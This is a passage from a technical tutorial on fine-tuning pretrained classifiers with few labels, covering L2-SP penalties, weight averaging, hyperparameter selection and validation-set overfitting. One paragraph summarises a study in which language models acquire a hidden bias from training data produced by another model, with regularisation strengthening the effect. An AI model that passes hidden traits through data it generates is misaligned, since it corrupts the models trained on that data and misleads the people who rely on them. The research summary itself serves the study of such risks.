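In the parabola example, suppose a weight starts at 3, the held-out loss is lowest at 4, and the loss is nearly flat in that direction, with h = 0.01. Weight decay with α = 0.1 moves the weight to 0.01 · 4/0.11 ≈ 0.36, while L2-SP with the same α moves it to (0.01 · 4 + 0.1 · 3)/0.11 ≈ 3.09. The held-out data have little effect on this weight, but the classifier's fit to the source data may have depended on it.

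Li and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on Places 365, a collection of scenes, or on ImageNet. They chose α by cross-validation. After fine-tuning, they put the original last layer back and measured how much accuracy the network had lost on its source task:

| Target data | Labels | Target accuracy: weight decay | Target accuracy: L2-SP | Source points lost: weight decay | Source points lost: L2-SP |
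|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 5,360 | 79.6% | 84.2% | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Dog breeds | 12,000 | 81.4% | 85.1% | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Caltech objects, 30 per class | 7,710 | 81.5% | 83.5% | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Caltech objects, 60 per class | 15,420 | 85.3% | 86.4% | 16.9 | 3.6 |

L2-SP was better on both measures in every row. On the Caltech images, its advantage in target accuracy was larger with fewer labels, as expected of a method that limits overfitting. It also did better than freezing the early layers, however many were frozen, and it added less than 1% to the computation.

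These runs lasted 9,000 steps with momentum of 0.9, and the learning rate started at 0.01 and fell to a tenth of that after step 6,000. The effective ηT is therefore about 630, which corresponds to a penalty of only 0.0016. The paper plots results for α between 0.001 and 1, and most of these penalties are much stronger than 0.0016. Stopping at 9,000 steps therefore did little to keep the weights near their starting values, which may be why L2-SP helped so much. In the earlier example of 50 steps at 0.1, an α of 0.01 would have almost no effect, because the short run already restricts the weights about twenty times as strongly.

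*On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) reports that early stopping no longer helps once the penalty is too strong. This doesn't rule out a gain from combining early stopping with a weaker penalty.

Results are less favourable with a few hundred labels. Lee and colleagues tested penalties for moving away from the original weights on their seven main shifts and found that an L1 penalty consistently worked better than a squared one. Li and colleagues had found the opposite, which they attributed to SGD working poorly with the abrupt change in the L1 penalty's slope at the original weights. Lee and colleagues used Adam, which may explain the disagreement.

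Even the L1 version was no clear improvement on ordinary full fine-tuning. It scored higher on three shifts and lower on four, and its average over the seven was 0.3 points lower. Its average rank was also worse (3.28 against 2.71, where lower is better), although the paper describes it as slightly better than full fine-tuning. Both methods used early stopping, so the penalty may have added little regularisation beyond that.

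A penalty also limits how far the weights move, but it doesn't control what they learn. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies language models that pick up a hidden bias, such as a fondness for cats, from training data made by another model. The models were trained using adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. Models with large adapters barely acquired the bias from 10,000 examples. With a tuned L1 or L2 penalty on the adapter, they acquired it about as strongly as models with a much smaller adapter, or more strongly. This may be because a penalty suppresses the fitting of individual examples but leaves patterns they all share. If every waterbird in a held-out set is on water, a penalty will not stop the classifier from using the water to identify waterbirds.

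### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

Another option is to let training run and go part of the way back afterwards. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, call this WiSE-FT. If θ₀ are the original weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, the final model uses

(1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

so α = 0 gives the original model and α = 1 the fine-tuned one. The final model is no larger or slower than either.

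If the loss is quadratic and training has reached θ*, averaging the original and fine-tuned weights covers the same fraction of the distance in every direction, such as half when α = 0.5. Early stopping covers most of the distance in steep directions and little in flat ones. Averaging therefore loses more of the changes that the labels most clearly support, but the user can try many values of α without training again.

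Averaging the weights θ₀ and θ₁ works because fine-tuning started from θ₀ and accuracy stays high along the straight line between them. Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random weights normally gives a model no better than guessing. If fine-tuning changed only the last layer, averaging the weights gives exactly the same result as averaging the two models' scores.

Wortsman and colleagues started from CLIP, which can classify images by matching them to captions such as "a photo of a lemon". They fine-tuned it on ImageNet and tested it there and on five related datasets, including sketches and artistic renditions:

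| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five others |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Every layer fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Every layer fine-tuned, then averaged, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Last layer fine-tuned, then averaged, α = 0.5 | 83.7% | 75.9% |

ImageNet is the target here because it supplied the labels for fine-tuning. Performance on the other datasets shows how much of the original model's broader ability remains. Fine-tuning every layer lowered that performance by 4.8 points. Averaging the weights more than recovered this loss and also improved ImageNet accuracy. Averaging only the last layer lost 1.5 points on ImageNet.

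The experiment had far more labels than a typical held-out set, but Wortsman and colleagues report that averaging also helps when fine-tuning data are scarce. They recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the task. Averaging gave the best trade-off of all the settings they varied, including the learning rate, the number of epochs and a penalty toward the original weights. Only keeping a running mean of the weights during training, another form of averaging, came close.

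The default α of 0.5 is riskier if the original model makes systematic errors. Suppose the original last layer gives a duck in a forest a waterbird score of −1, and retraining on balanced data raises it to 0.6. Averaging with α = 0.5 gives −0.2, so the model again calls the duck a landbird. With α = 0.8, the score is 0.28, and the model correctly calls it a waterbird. A weak original model is not always a problem, though. CLIP began with less than 30% accuracy on satellite and wildlife images, and averaging still raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 3.5 points on new regions and 6.2 points on new cameras.

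Later work has adapted the method to other settings:

- *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) applies it with few labels, including to networks that have no ready-made classifier. For those, the first model in the average is the network with a newly fitted last layer, and the second is the same model after full fine-tuning.
- *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) trains a new model to imitate the averaged one. This made ordinary fine-tuning significantly better, but the paper's own method, which trains on partly masked images, was better still, especially on shifted data.
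- *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages the weights of language models fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems. The averaged models were more likely to find a correct answer within several attempts, and they needed less data in later reinforcement learning. The task is generating answers rather than classifying, so this is only indirect evidence for classifiers.

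### Measuring and trading the loss of source accuracy

The drop in source performance from fine-tuning is the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' scores on the same labelled source examples, none of which either model trained on. If fine-tuning replaced the last layer with one for different classes, the fine-tuned model needs its old last layer back before scoring, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues. The measured drop then also includes any mismatch between the old layer and the new features, and refitting the layer on source data might recover part of it.

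Li and colleagues also tested a version of L2-SP that more heavily penalises changes to the weights to which the source predictions are most sensitive. It reduced the source loss by another 0.4 to 0.6 points and left target accuracy about the same. Estimating the sensitivities requires source data, and the simpler penalty is enough if only the target matters.

The value of source accuracy depends on how many source-like inputs the classifier will still receive. If a share q of future inputs resembles the target, overall accuracy is

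q · (target accuracy) + (1 − q) · (source accuracy)

In the CLIP experiment, full fine-tuning gained 9.6 points on ImageNet and lost 4.8 points on the five other datasets, which stand in for the source data. It was therefore better than the original model only if more than a third of inputs resembled ImageNet. The averaged model was better than both, whatever the share of ImageNet-like inputs.

A simpler rule is to limit the drop in source accuracy, for example to two points, and choose the setting with the best target score within that limit. The limit is easy to check accurately because source labels are usually plentiful. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 0.4 points with 10,000 source labels and 2.8 points with 200 target labels. But a strict limit can rule out the intended correction, such as making a Waterbirds classifier ignore the background, which always lowers source accuracy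 somewhat.

Target accuracy alone doesn't reliably show how much accuracy a model has lost on the source data. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model for ten epochs at learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003. The two runs differed in accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points on the shifted datasets. A few hundred target labels could not have distinguished the runs, but a source test set might have. When two learning rates score about the same on the selection part, the lower one is usually safer.

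### What the training curves look like

Plotting the losses, the accuracies and the distance from the original weights, ‖θ − θ₀‖, after each epoch is often enough to diagnose a bad setting. The distance can be computed without labels.

| Problem | Loss on the fitting part | Accuracy on the selection part | Source accuracy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate too high | Jumps up and down, or rises | Erratic, often below the original model | Drops within the first few steps | Lower the rate by a factor of three to ten |
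| Rate too low | Falls slowly and is still falling at the end | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Raise the rate or train for longer |
| Training too long | Falls nearly to zero | Rises, then levels off or falls | Keeps slipping | Keep an earlier epoch, or add a penalty |

The parabola explains the first row. Each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηh, so when ηh is above 2, every step overshoots by more than the last. With η = 0.1 and h = 25, the factor is −1.5, and ten steps leave the weight 58 times as far from θ* as it started. If ηh is between 1 and 2, the weight jumps from one side of θ* to the other but still converges. The direction with the largest h therefore limits the learning rate for all the others. This problem is often harder to notice with Adam, because its step size doesn't grow with the gradient, so the loss fluctuates at a high level instead of diverging.

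Overtraining often raises the selection loss before it lowers the accuracy. A network that has fitted every example can keep lowering the fitting loss by becoming more confident. This raises the loss on new examples it misclassifies, without changing how many it misclassifies. A rise in selection loss with steady accuracy is therefore a reason to watch the next few epochs, but it justifies stopping only if the application uses the predicted probabilities.

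## Choosing the settings when labels are few

An engineer can choose between runs by comparing their accuracy on the selection part, but the labels in that part can't also be used to update the weights. With a few hundred labels, the engineer has to decide how many to set aside for comparing settings, and whether a comparison on so few examples is reliable enough to act on.

### Four ways to use 400 labels

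Suppose a held-out set contains 400 birds: 200 landbirds on land, 40 landbirds on water, 120 waterbirds on water and 40 waterbirds on land. An engineer has nine settings to compare, one for each combination of three learning rates and three penalty strengths.

Using fixed defaults avoids the comparison:

1. Take the learning rate, penalty and number of epochs from an earlier problem.
2. Train on all 400 birds.

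This needs no group labels unless the method itself balances the groups.

A single split uses half of the labels for the comparison:

1. Divide each group in half at random, so that the fitting part and the selection part each contain 100, 20, 60 and 20 birds.
2. Train the original model on the fitting part with each of the nine settings, and score it on the selection part after every epoch.
3. Keep the weights from the best combination of setting and epoch.

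Dividing each group in half requires a group label for every bird. An ordinary random split doesn't need group labels, but it could easily put 14 or 26 birds from a group of 40 in the fitting part instead of 20.

After choosing a setting with a split, one can refit by returning to the original model and training it on all 400 birds with that setting. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) chooses its penalty with a split and then refits.

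Five-fold cross-validation lets every bird take part in both fitting and selection:

1. Divide each group into five folds, so that each fold contains 40, 8, 24 and 8 birds.
2. For each setting, train five models. Each one trains on four of the folds (320 birds) and predicts the labels of the fifth.
3. Pool the 400 predictions and compute one score for the setting.
4. Refit on all 400 birds with the best setting.

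Pooling matters most for worst-group accuracy. A fold has only eight waterbirds on land, so one mistake changes that group's accuracy by 12.5 points. Averaging the five worst-group accuracies would also give too low a figure, because the worst group in a fold is often worst only by chance. The stopping epoch should be the same for all five models. If each model stopped at its own best epoch, its stopping point would depend on the same labels used to score it.

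| Procedure | Labels that update the final weights | Labels that score each setting | Smallest group when scoring | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed defaults | 400 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Single split | 200 | 200 | 20 | 9 |
| Split, then refit | 400 | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| Five folds, then refit | 400 | 400 | 40 | 46 |

If the true accuracy on the smallest group is 85%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 8 points with 20 birds and 5.6 points with 40. Cross-validation therefore gives a more reliable comparison, but it needs about five times as many runs. The extra computation is negligible when training only the last layer on saved features, but not when training a whole network. All four procedures need a separate test set to measure the accuracy of the final model.

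### When to stop a refit

The best number of epochs for 200 birds may not be the best for 400, and refitting on all 400 leaves no selection part to check it. At a fixed batch size, the same number of epochs takes twice as many steps on 400 birds, so the engineer has to choose whether to keep epochs or steps constant.

The error formula from the previous section, with the same example values, shows how much this choice matters:

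| Model | Labels | Steps | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the split, stopped at its best point | 200 | 109 | 0.033 |
| Refit with the same number of steps | 400 | 109 | 0.022 |
| Refit with the best number of steps | 400 | 160 | 0.020 |
| Refit with the same number of epochs | 400 | 219 | 0.021 |

The best stopping point again lies between the points given by the two rules, but refitting with either rule works much better than keeping the model trained on half the labels. In this example, doubling the number of labels helps more than stopping at exactly the right point.

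A bigger danger is that the best epoch was best only by chance. Accuracy on 200 birds fluctuates from epoch to epoch, and a run that shuffled the same birds differently might have peaked at a different epoch. Averaging the curves from several runs before choosing the epoch reduces this risk. Cross-validation already averages over several runs, and its refit adds only 80 birds to the 320 that each model trained on, so the best stopping point changes less.

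A penalty can replace early stopping. DFR's solver runs until the weights settle, so there is no epoch to choose. In the previous section's example, the penalty added to the average loss should halve when the number of labels doubles. DFR sums the losses instead of averaging them, so keeping the same C has this effect. The rule is only approximate for DFR, because it comes from a squared penalty and DFR uses an absolute-value penalty.

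Another option is to skip the refit, keep the five models from cross-validation and average their scores. Each model's stopping epoch was chosen using held-out birds, and each bird was in the training data for four of the five models. If fine-tuning changed only the last layer, averaging the five sets of weights gives a single model with the same scores.

### Which score to maximise

The choice of score can decide which setting wins. Suppose three settings classify this many birds correctly in the 200-bird selection part:

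| Setting | Landbird on land (of 100) | Landbird on water (of 20) | Waterbird on water (of 60) | Waterbird on land (of 20) | Mean | Class-balanced | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 14 | 57 | 13 | 91.0% | 90.4% | 65% |
| B | 92 | 17 | 54 | 17 | 90.0% | 89.8% | 85% |
| C | 93 | 13 | 59 | 16 | 90.5% | 91.0% | 65% |

A scores best on mean accuracy. This criterion needs only class labels, and it is the right one if future birds will come in the same mixture as in the selection part.

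C has the highest class-balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. This metric also needs only class labels. It gives a rare class as much weight as a common one, but it doesn't do the same for a rare group. C does well on waterbirds overall but misclassifies seven of the 20 landbirds on water.

B's worst-group accuracy is 20 points higher. Measuring this requires a group label for every bird in the selection part. The fitting part needs no group labels if the split is random and the method weights examples by confidence, as automatic feature reweighting does. The drawback of choosing by worst-group accuracy is that, with 20 birds in a group, it changes in steps of five points, so several settings will often tie.

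The average loss needs only class labels, and it can distinguish between settings that classify the same birds correctly but with different confidence. The highest average loss in any group is a smoother alternative to worst-group accuracy, though it also needs group labels. However, a single confident mistake can dominate the loss. A bird whose correct label gets a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the total, as much as ten birds at 0.5. If that bird's label is wrong, the better model gets a higher loss. Choosing by loss also tends to select earlier epochs than choosing by accuracy.

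Identifying the groups doesn't always require extra annotation. The usual score on FMoW, the satellite dataset, is accuracy in the region of the world where the classifier does worst, and the images normally come with their location. The usual score on iWildCam, a dataset of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, is macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

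### AutoFT

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *AutoFT*, use labelled examples from a shifted distribution only to choose settings. They start with CLIP and a large labelled training set for the task. Their method has an outer loop that proposes settings and an inner loop that tries them:

1. The outer loop proposes a learning rate, a weight decay, a random seed and nine loss weights.
2. The inner loop starts from the pretrained model and fine-tunes it on the training set with these settings, usually for only 10 to 100 steps.
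3. The outer loop scores the resulting model on up to 1,000 labelled examples from the shifted distribution.
4. After 100 to 500 trials, the model trains in full on the training set with the best settings, using early stopping on unshifted validation data.

The inner loop minimises Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ. The nine terms Lᵢ are three losses that reward correct predictions, two that control confidence, two penalties on the size of the model's weights and two on their distance from the pretrained weights. L2-SP and ordinary fine-tuning are close to special cases of this objective. Each wᵢ can range from 0.0001 to 10. The outer loop models which values were common in good trials and which were common in bad ones, and favours the former when proposing new settings.

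The table gives macro F1 on iWildCam for cameras that supplied training images and for new cameras. The new test cameras also differ from those in the shifted validation set.

| Method | Training cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| AutoFT | 51.0 | 38.3 |
| AutoFT, settings chosen on unshifted examples | 52.3 | 35.8 |
| AutoFT, loss weights and settings learned on FMoW | 49.9 | 35.5 |
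| AutoFT, separate settings for each layer | 47.8 | 34.6 |
| AutoFT, random search | 29.8 | 24.5 |

Most of the gain on new cameras came from using shifted examples. With unshifted examples, the same search improved on ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.8 points. The last two rows show that a search can also hurt performance. With separate settings for each layer, the search overfit the small validation set, and random search with the same budget produced a model ten points worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

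With 200 shifted examples, AutoFT scored 37.2 on new cameras, keeping two-thirds of the gain it made with 1,000. With 10,000, it scored 37.8. These results relied on more labels than those counts suggest, because Choi and colleagues also used unshifted validation data to choose how many shifted examples to use, with 5,000 as one of the options.

AutoFT beat the best competing method by 2.7 points on images from new cameras. On FMoW, its worst-region accuracy was 42.3%, compared with 39.2% for ordinary fine-tuning and 41.3% for the best competing method. On five datasets related to ImageNet, its average accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 54.8% for ordinary fine-tuning and 60.5% for fitting the last layer first. The number of shifted labels in the ImageNet experiment is uncertain, because the main text gives 1,000 and the appendix 15,000. On CIFAR-10, choosing settings with 100 shifted examples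 was no more reliable than with 100 unshifted ones. Accuracy ranged from 94.5% to 95.5% depending on the shifted dataset, compared with 95.1% for unshifted examples.

AutoFT is meant to produce a model that works under new shifts, such as cameras that appear in neither dataset, so it uses the 1,000 held-out examples only to choose how to train. Fitting those examples directly, as other methods do, would teach the model about the particular cameras that took them. Direct fitting is a better use of the labels if they come from the distribution the model must classify, because AutoFT reduces all 1,000 to a dozen numbers. AutoFT also needs the large training set again, while DFR needs only the trained network and the held-out examples.

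Choi and colleagues did not fit the same network directly to the 1,000 examples, so their results don't show how much doing so would raise or lower accuracy. In their list of published FMoW results, DFR has a worst-region accuracy of 42.8%, compared with 35.7% for standard training on the same kind of network. AutoFT reached 51.8%, but with a much larger pretrained model.

### Validation sets larger than the training set

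Many few-shot results depend on far more labels than the methods train on. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this the "validation set illusion" in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*. A method may train on one to ten examples per class after its developers have tuned it on a large labelled validation set from the same target data, even though anyone who had those labels could train on them too.

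Luo and colleagues show how much the choice of settings can matter. They fine-tuned DINOv2-small, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, on ten training sets of EuroSAT satellite images, each with one labelled image per class. Across these sets, the best number of epochs ranged from 15 to 40, the best learning rate for the pretrained layers from 0.000002 to 0.00005, and the best rate for the new last layer from 0.01 to 0.2. Some of this variation probably arose because different settings performed almost equally well. But in one of the tasks, accuracy ranged from about 20% to more than 60% depending on the learning rates.

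Choosing settings by five-fold cross-validation did worse than using the settings that worked best on average across many tasks from the same dataset, especially with few examples per class. One reason is that each fold contains so few examples. Another is that each model trains on fewer examples than the final model, which may need different settings. The comparison favors the average settings, because finding them requires labels from many tasks, and a real user has labels for only one.

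As an alternative, Luo and colleagues train a model with every setting in a small grid and average the models' scores for each class. In the table, the grid has nine combinations of learning rates and each task has one label per class:

| Dataset | Range over nine settings | Average of the nine accuracies | Accuracy after averaging scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 42.5–71.0% | 60.0% | 70.2% |
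| Aircraft | 60.5–61.9% | 61.4% | 63.4% |

On EuroSAT, averaging the models' scores came within a point of the best single setting, even though three of the nine settings scored below 46%. On Aircraft, it beat every single setting. Averaging doesn't require setting aside labels to choose a setting, so all 400 birds in the earlier example could be used for fitting. It still needs a good default, because the centre of the grid comes from tuning on another dataset. It also multiplies the compute for each prediction by the number of models, unless only the last layer differs, in which case the weights can be averaged instead.

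The methods differed little once Luo and colleagues averaged each one's results over settings. Starting from CLIP's image network, full fine-tuning averaged 81.0% over ten datasets, and seven methods that train only a small number of parameters scored between 81.2% and 82.3%. Results varied more with the pretrained model, from 68.9% with a ResNet-50 to 85.3% with DINOv2-base.

*LAMP* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how performance depends on the number of validation labels. LAMP freezes CLIP and corrects its class scores with predictors fitted to labelled images. One predictor uses CLIP's final features, and three others use features from different layers. LAMP uses validation labels to choose how to mix the predictors, and the mix can leave out all three layer predictors.

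The test used four fitting images per class, with ten random draws of those images and two versions of CLIP. For EuroSAT, which has ten classes, the gains over the predictor that uses only the final features were:

| Validation images per class | Total validation labels | Gain with ViT-B/16 | Gain with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Search chose the final-feature predictor in 19 of 20 cases over both networks | |
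| 4 | 40 | 3.3 points | 4.9 points |
| All 540 | 5,400 | 5.3 points | 6.7 points |

When the search had all the validation labels, it used 135 times as many labels to choose the mix as LAMP used to fit the predictors. Forty validation labels were enough for about two-thirds of the gain. With ten, accuracy can take only 11 values, so a search over hundreds of mixes will produce many ties. This may explain why the search kept choosing the simpler predictor. The 20 cases are not independent, because they all used the same ten validation images. Another ten might have led to a different choice.

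Even 40 labels might have been more useful for fitting than for choosing settings. Across eleven datasets, the final-feature predictor with ViT-B/16 averaged 76.3% with four fitting images per class and 79.3% with eight, while LAMP averaged 77.7% with four. This suggests that four more fitting images per class can help more than a better choice of layers. But all these figures come from runs with full validation sets, so they don't show how to divide a small label budget.

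### Tuning one number without a validation set

Cross-validation can work with very few labels when there is only one number to choose. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, studied classifiers that combine CLIP's text features for a class name with the average features of K labelled images. The combined vector for class c is

λμ_c + (1 − λ)t_c

where μ_c is the average of the image features and t_c is the text vector. An image goes to the class whose combined vector points in the most similar direction. Published methods often choose λ with extra labels, and some have even used the test set.

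The study instead chooses λ by leave-one-out, which is cross-validation with one example in each fold:

1. Pick one of 101 values of λ between 0 and 1.
2. Classify each labelled image after removing it from the average for its own class.
3. Repeat for every value and keep the λ that classifies the most images correctly.

Removing an image x from a class of K images with average μ_c changes the average to (Kμ_c − x)/(K − 1), so the procedure takes less than a second. Accuracy was 0.8 points lower than with the λ chosen on the test labels, averaged over ten datasets, five networks and between 2 and 16 images per class.

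Cross-validation failed in the study by Luo and colleagues, but the task was very different. They were tuning two learning rates and a number of epochs for a whole network. In the blending study, the features are fixed, all classes share one λ, and leaving out one image barely changes the classifier. Even there, choosing a separate λ for each class by leave-one-out did worse, because each value then depended on only K images.

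Leave-one-out chooses λ for an average of K − 1 images per class, but the final average uses all K. The study corrects for this by multiplying λ/(1 − λ) by K/(K − 1), which raises λ from 0.5 to 0.67 when there are two images per class. The correction added 0.3 points with two images per class and nothing with eight, so the mismatch between selection and refitting had little effect here too.

Even the λ chosen on the test labels did worse than two linear classifiers that need no validation set. CLAP, which penalises moving the class vectors away from the text vectors, beat it by 1.9 points on average, and LP++, which calculates its step sizes from the data, beat it by 1.5. DFR has a similar advantage over methods that use group labels only for tuning. Using the labels to fit a more flexible last layer, with some protection against overfitting, can help more than finding the best value of one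 setting.

### Choosing a whole recipe

A hospital adapting a model may have to choose the pretrained network and which layers to update, as well as the numerical settings. *AutoAdapt* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) treats each combination of choices as one recipe. A recipe specifies the pretrained model, how much of it to update (from a frozen network to full fine-tuning), how to weight and sample patients, and which inputs to use, which can be health records, recordings such as heart traces, or both.

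1. Divide the labelled patients into folds, keeping all recordings of one patient together.
2. Fit every recipe on all but one fold, predict the patients in that fold, and repeat until every patient has a prediction.
3. Turn the scores, along with measures of how similar the source and target are, into a weight for each recipe.
4. Move some or all of the weight back to a simple default recipe if the evidence is unreliable.
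5. Refit every recipe that still has weight on all the patients, and combine their predictions.

Keeping each patient's recordings in one fold is essential because they resemble each other. If they were split across folds, the score would partly measure how well the model recognises a patient it has already seen. The same applies to several photographs of one bird.

In step 4, the final weights are ρ times the weights from step 3, plus 1 − ρ on the default. The reliability ρ depends on how many patients had the outcome, how often the combination beats the default when the patients are resampled, and whether it still beats the default when any one patient who had the outcome is removed. For example, with ρ = 0.3, a patient whose risk is 80% under the combination and 50% under the default gets a final risk estimate of 59%.

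With 32 patients who had the outcome and 32 who didn't, AutoAdapt averaged an AUROC of 0.701 on six intensive-care tasks at a new hospital, compared with 0.656 for the best competing method. AUROC is the chance that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. On a second dataset, where each task had only one to six patients with the outcome, AutoAdapt beat every method it was compared with on all six tasks.

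These results are weaker evidence than they look, because Wang and colleagues also used both datasets to develop the method. When only one patient had the outcome, the data can hardly be used to compare recipes, because the model that makes the prediction for this patient was trained on nobody with the outcome. Any good performance then has to come from the default recipe and from choices made on other data.

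### When a default is safer

A sweep is worthwhile if the settings differ by more than the likely error in comparing them. In Luo and colleagues' study, the best and worst of the nine settings were 28 points apart on EuroSAT, so even a rough comparison could rule out the worst. On Aircraft they were 1.5 points apart, so choosing the best one with a small selection part would have been almost random.

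The noise in a comparison of two settings is easiest to judge from the examples on which they disagree. If the default and an alternative disagree on 20 of the 200 birds set aside for choosing settings, and the alternative is right on 12 of them, it leads by four birds, or two percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.2 points. This is too little evidence to abandon a default that has worked elsewhere. If the alternative is right on 16 of the 20, it leads by six points and switching makes sense. For worst-group accuracy, only disagreements within the small groups count, and there may be just three or four. The lead needed to justify switching should grow with the number of alternatives, because one of them is likely to look good by chance.

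Default settings are safer than tuned ones when only about ten examples from the smallest important group can be set aside for tuning, provided that the defaults come from a similar network with the same optimiser and the same trained layers. They should also have worked on more than one dataset with a similar number of labels. Defaults that keep the model close to its original weights are less risky than ones that rely heavily on the new labels.

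A bad default can hurt performance more than a setting chosen by a noisy sweep. The blending study also tested Gaussian discriminant analysis, which fits a normal distribution to the features of each class, and blended its scores with CLIP's original ones. With two labelled images per class, the default blending weight gave 57.8%, worse than the 64.8% of CLIP without adaptation. Choosing the weight by leave-one-out gave 64.6%, and choosing it on extra validation labels gave 70.2%. With 16 images per class, the three ways of setting the weight gave results within half a point of each other. Automatic feature reweighting shows a similar risk. In the experiments with exactly 100 steps, using the best γ for Waterbirds on CelebA would have lowered the CelebA result by nine points.

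A single comparison between the original model and the one fine-tuned with the default settings would catch the worst of these failures. If there are enough labels for a few more comparisons, a coarse sweep of the learning rate is the next thing to try.

Missing the best setting often lowers performance only slightly. In five of six searches in Kutlusan and Li's segmentation experiments, the setting that scored best on validation data was not the best on at least one shifted test set, but the loss in performance was small. Selecting settings is easier in segmentation because each image supplies thousands of labelled pixels. With only 20 birds in the smallest group, the same search could pick a worse setting.

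## Overfitting to the validation set and how to detect it

An engineer who tunes a model on a few hundred labels can overfit them in two ways. The weights can adapt to accidental features of the images in the fitting part, such as one photographer's lighting. Or a setting can win the comparison because it happens to suit the images in the selection part. The accuracies on the fitting part, the selection part and the test set usually show which has happened, as in these hypothetical cases:

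| What happened | Fitting part | Selection part | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little overfitting | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| The weights fit the particular images | 100% | 84% | 84% |
| The setting won by chance | 93% | 96% | 92% |
| Both | 100% | 88% | 84% |
| The test images differ from the others | 93% | 92% | 80% |

All three columns should use the same measure, without the example weights used in the loss. A perfect fitting score can be harmless, but it is a problem if a lower learning rate, an earlier epoch or a stronger penalty would give a better selection score. After the classifier is refit on both the fitting and selection parts, only the test set can reveal either kind of overfitting.

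A single gap between the selection and test scores is weak evidence of overfitting. With 100 selection images, 200 test images and a true accuracy of 92%, the gap has a standard error of 3.3 points even without any selection. It therefore helps to calculate how large a gap to expect.

### How much too good the winner looks

If a model with true accuracy p is scored on n examples, its measured accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 selection images and a true accuracy of 92%, the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points.

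Suppose an engineer compares eight equally accurate settings. If their errors are independent and the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest score is on average 1.42 standard errors above the true accuracy. That score is nearly 96%, which overstates the true accuracy by about 3.9 points. The exact binomial calculation gives 3.6 points, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

| Equally good settings | Standard errors above the truth | Excess with 100 images | Excess with 50 images |
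|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points |
| 8 | 1.42 | 3.9 points | 5.5 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 4.8 points | 6.8 points |

The last column applies to a group of 50 examples, again with a true accuracy of 92%, which gives a standard error of 3.8 points. Calculated exactly, the excess for eight settings is about 5 points, so the winning setting would score about 97% on the group.

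In practice, the settings tend to misclassify the same difficult images, because they all start from the same model and are tested on the same images. Their errors are therefore not independent. If each pair of settings disagrees on a share d of the images in a two-class problem, the excess for eight settings is about 1.42 · √(d/(2n)). Independent errors would give disagreement on 14.7% of images and an excess of 3.9 points. If the settings disagree on only 4%, the excess falls to 2.0 points.

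Each epoch at which training could stop also counts as a setting. Eight runs of 20 epochs produce 160 validation scores, but models from neighbouring epochs make nearly the same predictions. The best of these scores therefore overstates performance by more than the best of eight would, but by much less than the best of 160 independent scores.

An engineer can estimate the excess without new labels or training, provided that every run saved its predictions on the selection part:

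1. Divide the selection images in half at random.
2. Find the setting and epoch that score best on one half.
3. Subtract their score on the other half.
4. Repeat a few hundred times and average the differences.

The result applies to choosing with half as many images. Dividing it by √2 gives a rough figure for the full selection part.

If the settings are equally good, the one that scores highest by chance is as good a choice as any, and only the estimate of its accuracy is wrong. If they differ, a worse model can also score highest by chance. Suppose one setting has a true accuracy of 92% and another 90%, and they disagree on ten of 100 images. If ties are broken at random, the worse setting is chosen about a quarter of the time.

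### Why worst-group accuracy starts too low

Measured worst-group accuracy is biased downward even when there is only one model. Suppose a model is 85% accurate on each of four groups, with 50 examples per group. Each group's score has a standard error of 5 points, and the lowest of the four scores is on average 5.2 points below the true accuracy. The measured worst-group accuracy is therefore about 80% on average, because taking the minimum selects the group with the unluckiest sample.

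Choosing the best of eight settings by this measure pushes the score back up. In the same example, with independent errors, the winner's worst-group score averages 84.6%, very close to the true value. The two biases cancel here only because all four groups are equally hard. If one group's accuracy is 75% and the others' is 95%, the same group nearly always comes last, so the minimum has little downward bias. The winner's score could then overstate its true worst-group accuracy by almost nine points.

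Identifying the worst group on the selection part and then measuring that group's accuracy on the test set gives a fairer estimate, because the choice of group doesn't depend on the test labels.

### Reusing the same labels

The calculations so far assume that the engineer listed the settings before seeing any scores. In that case, the chance that at least one of k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most

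2k · exp(−2ε²n)

With eight settings scored on 100 images, there is 95% confidence that every score is within 17 points of its true value. With 100 settings, the margin is 20 points. These are worst-case margins, but they grow slowly with the number of settings.

Adaptive data analysis is the study of what happens when earlier results influence later choices. An engineer might find that a lower learning rate helps, keep it, try several penalties and then change the layers. The model then depends on the selection images, even though no gradient used their labels. The formula assumes that each model is independent of the images used to score it, so it no longer applies.

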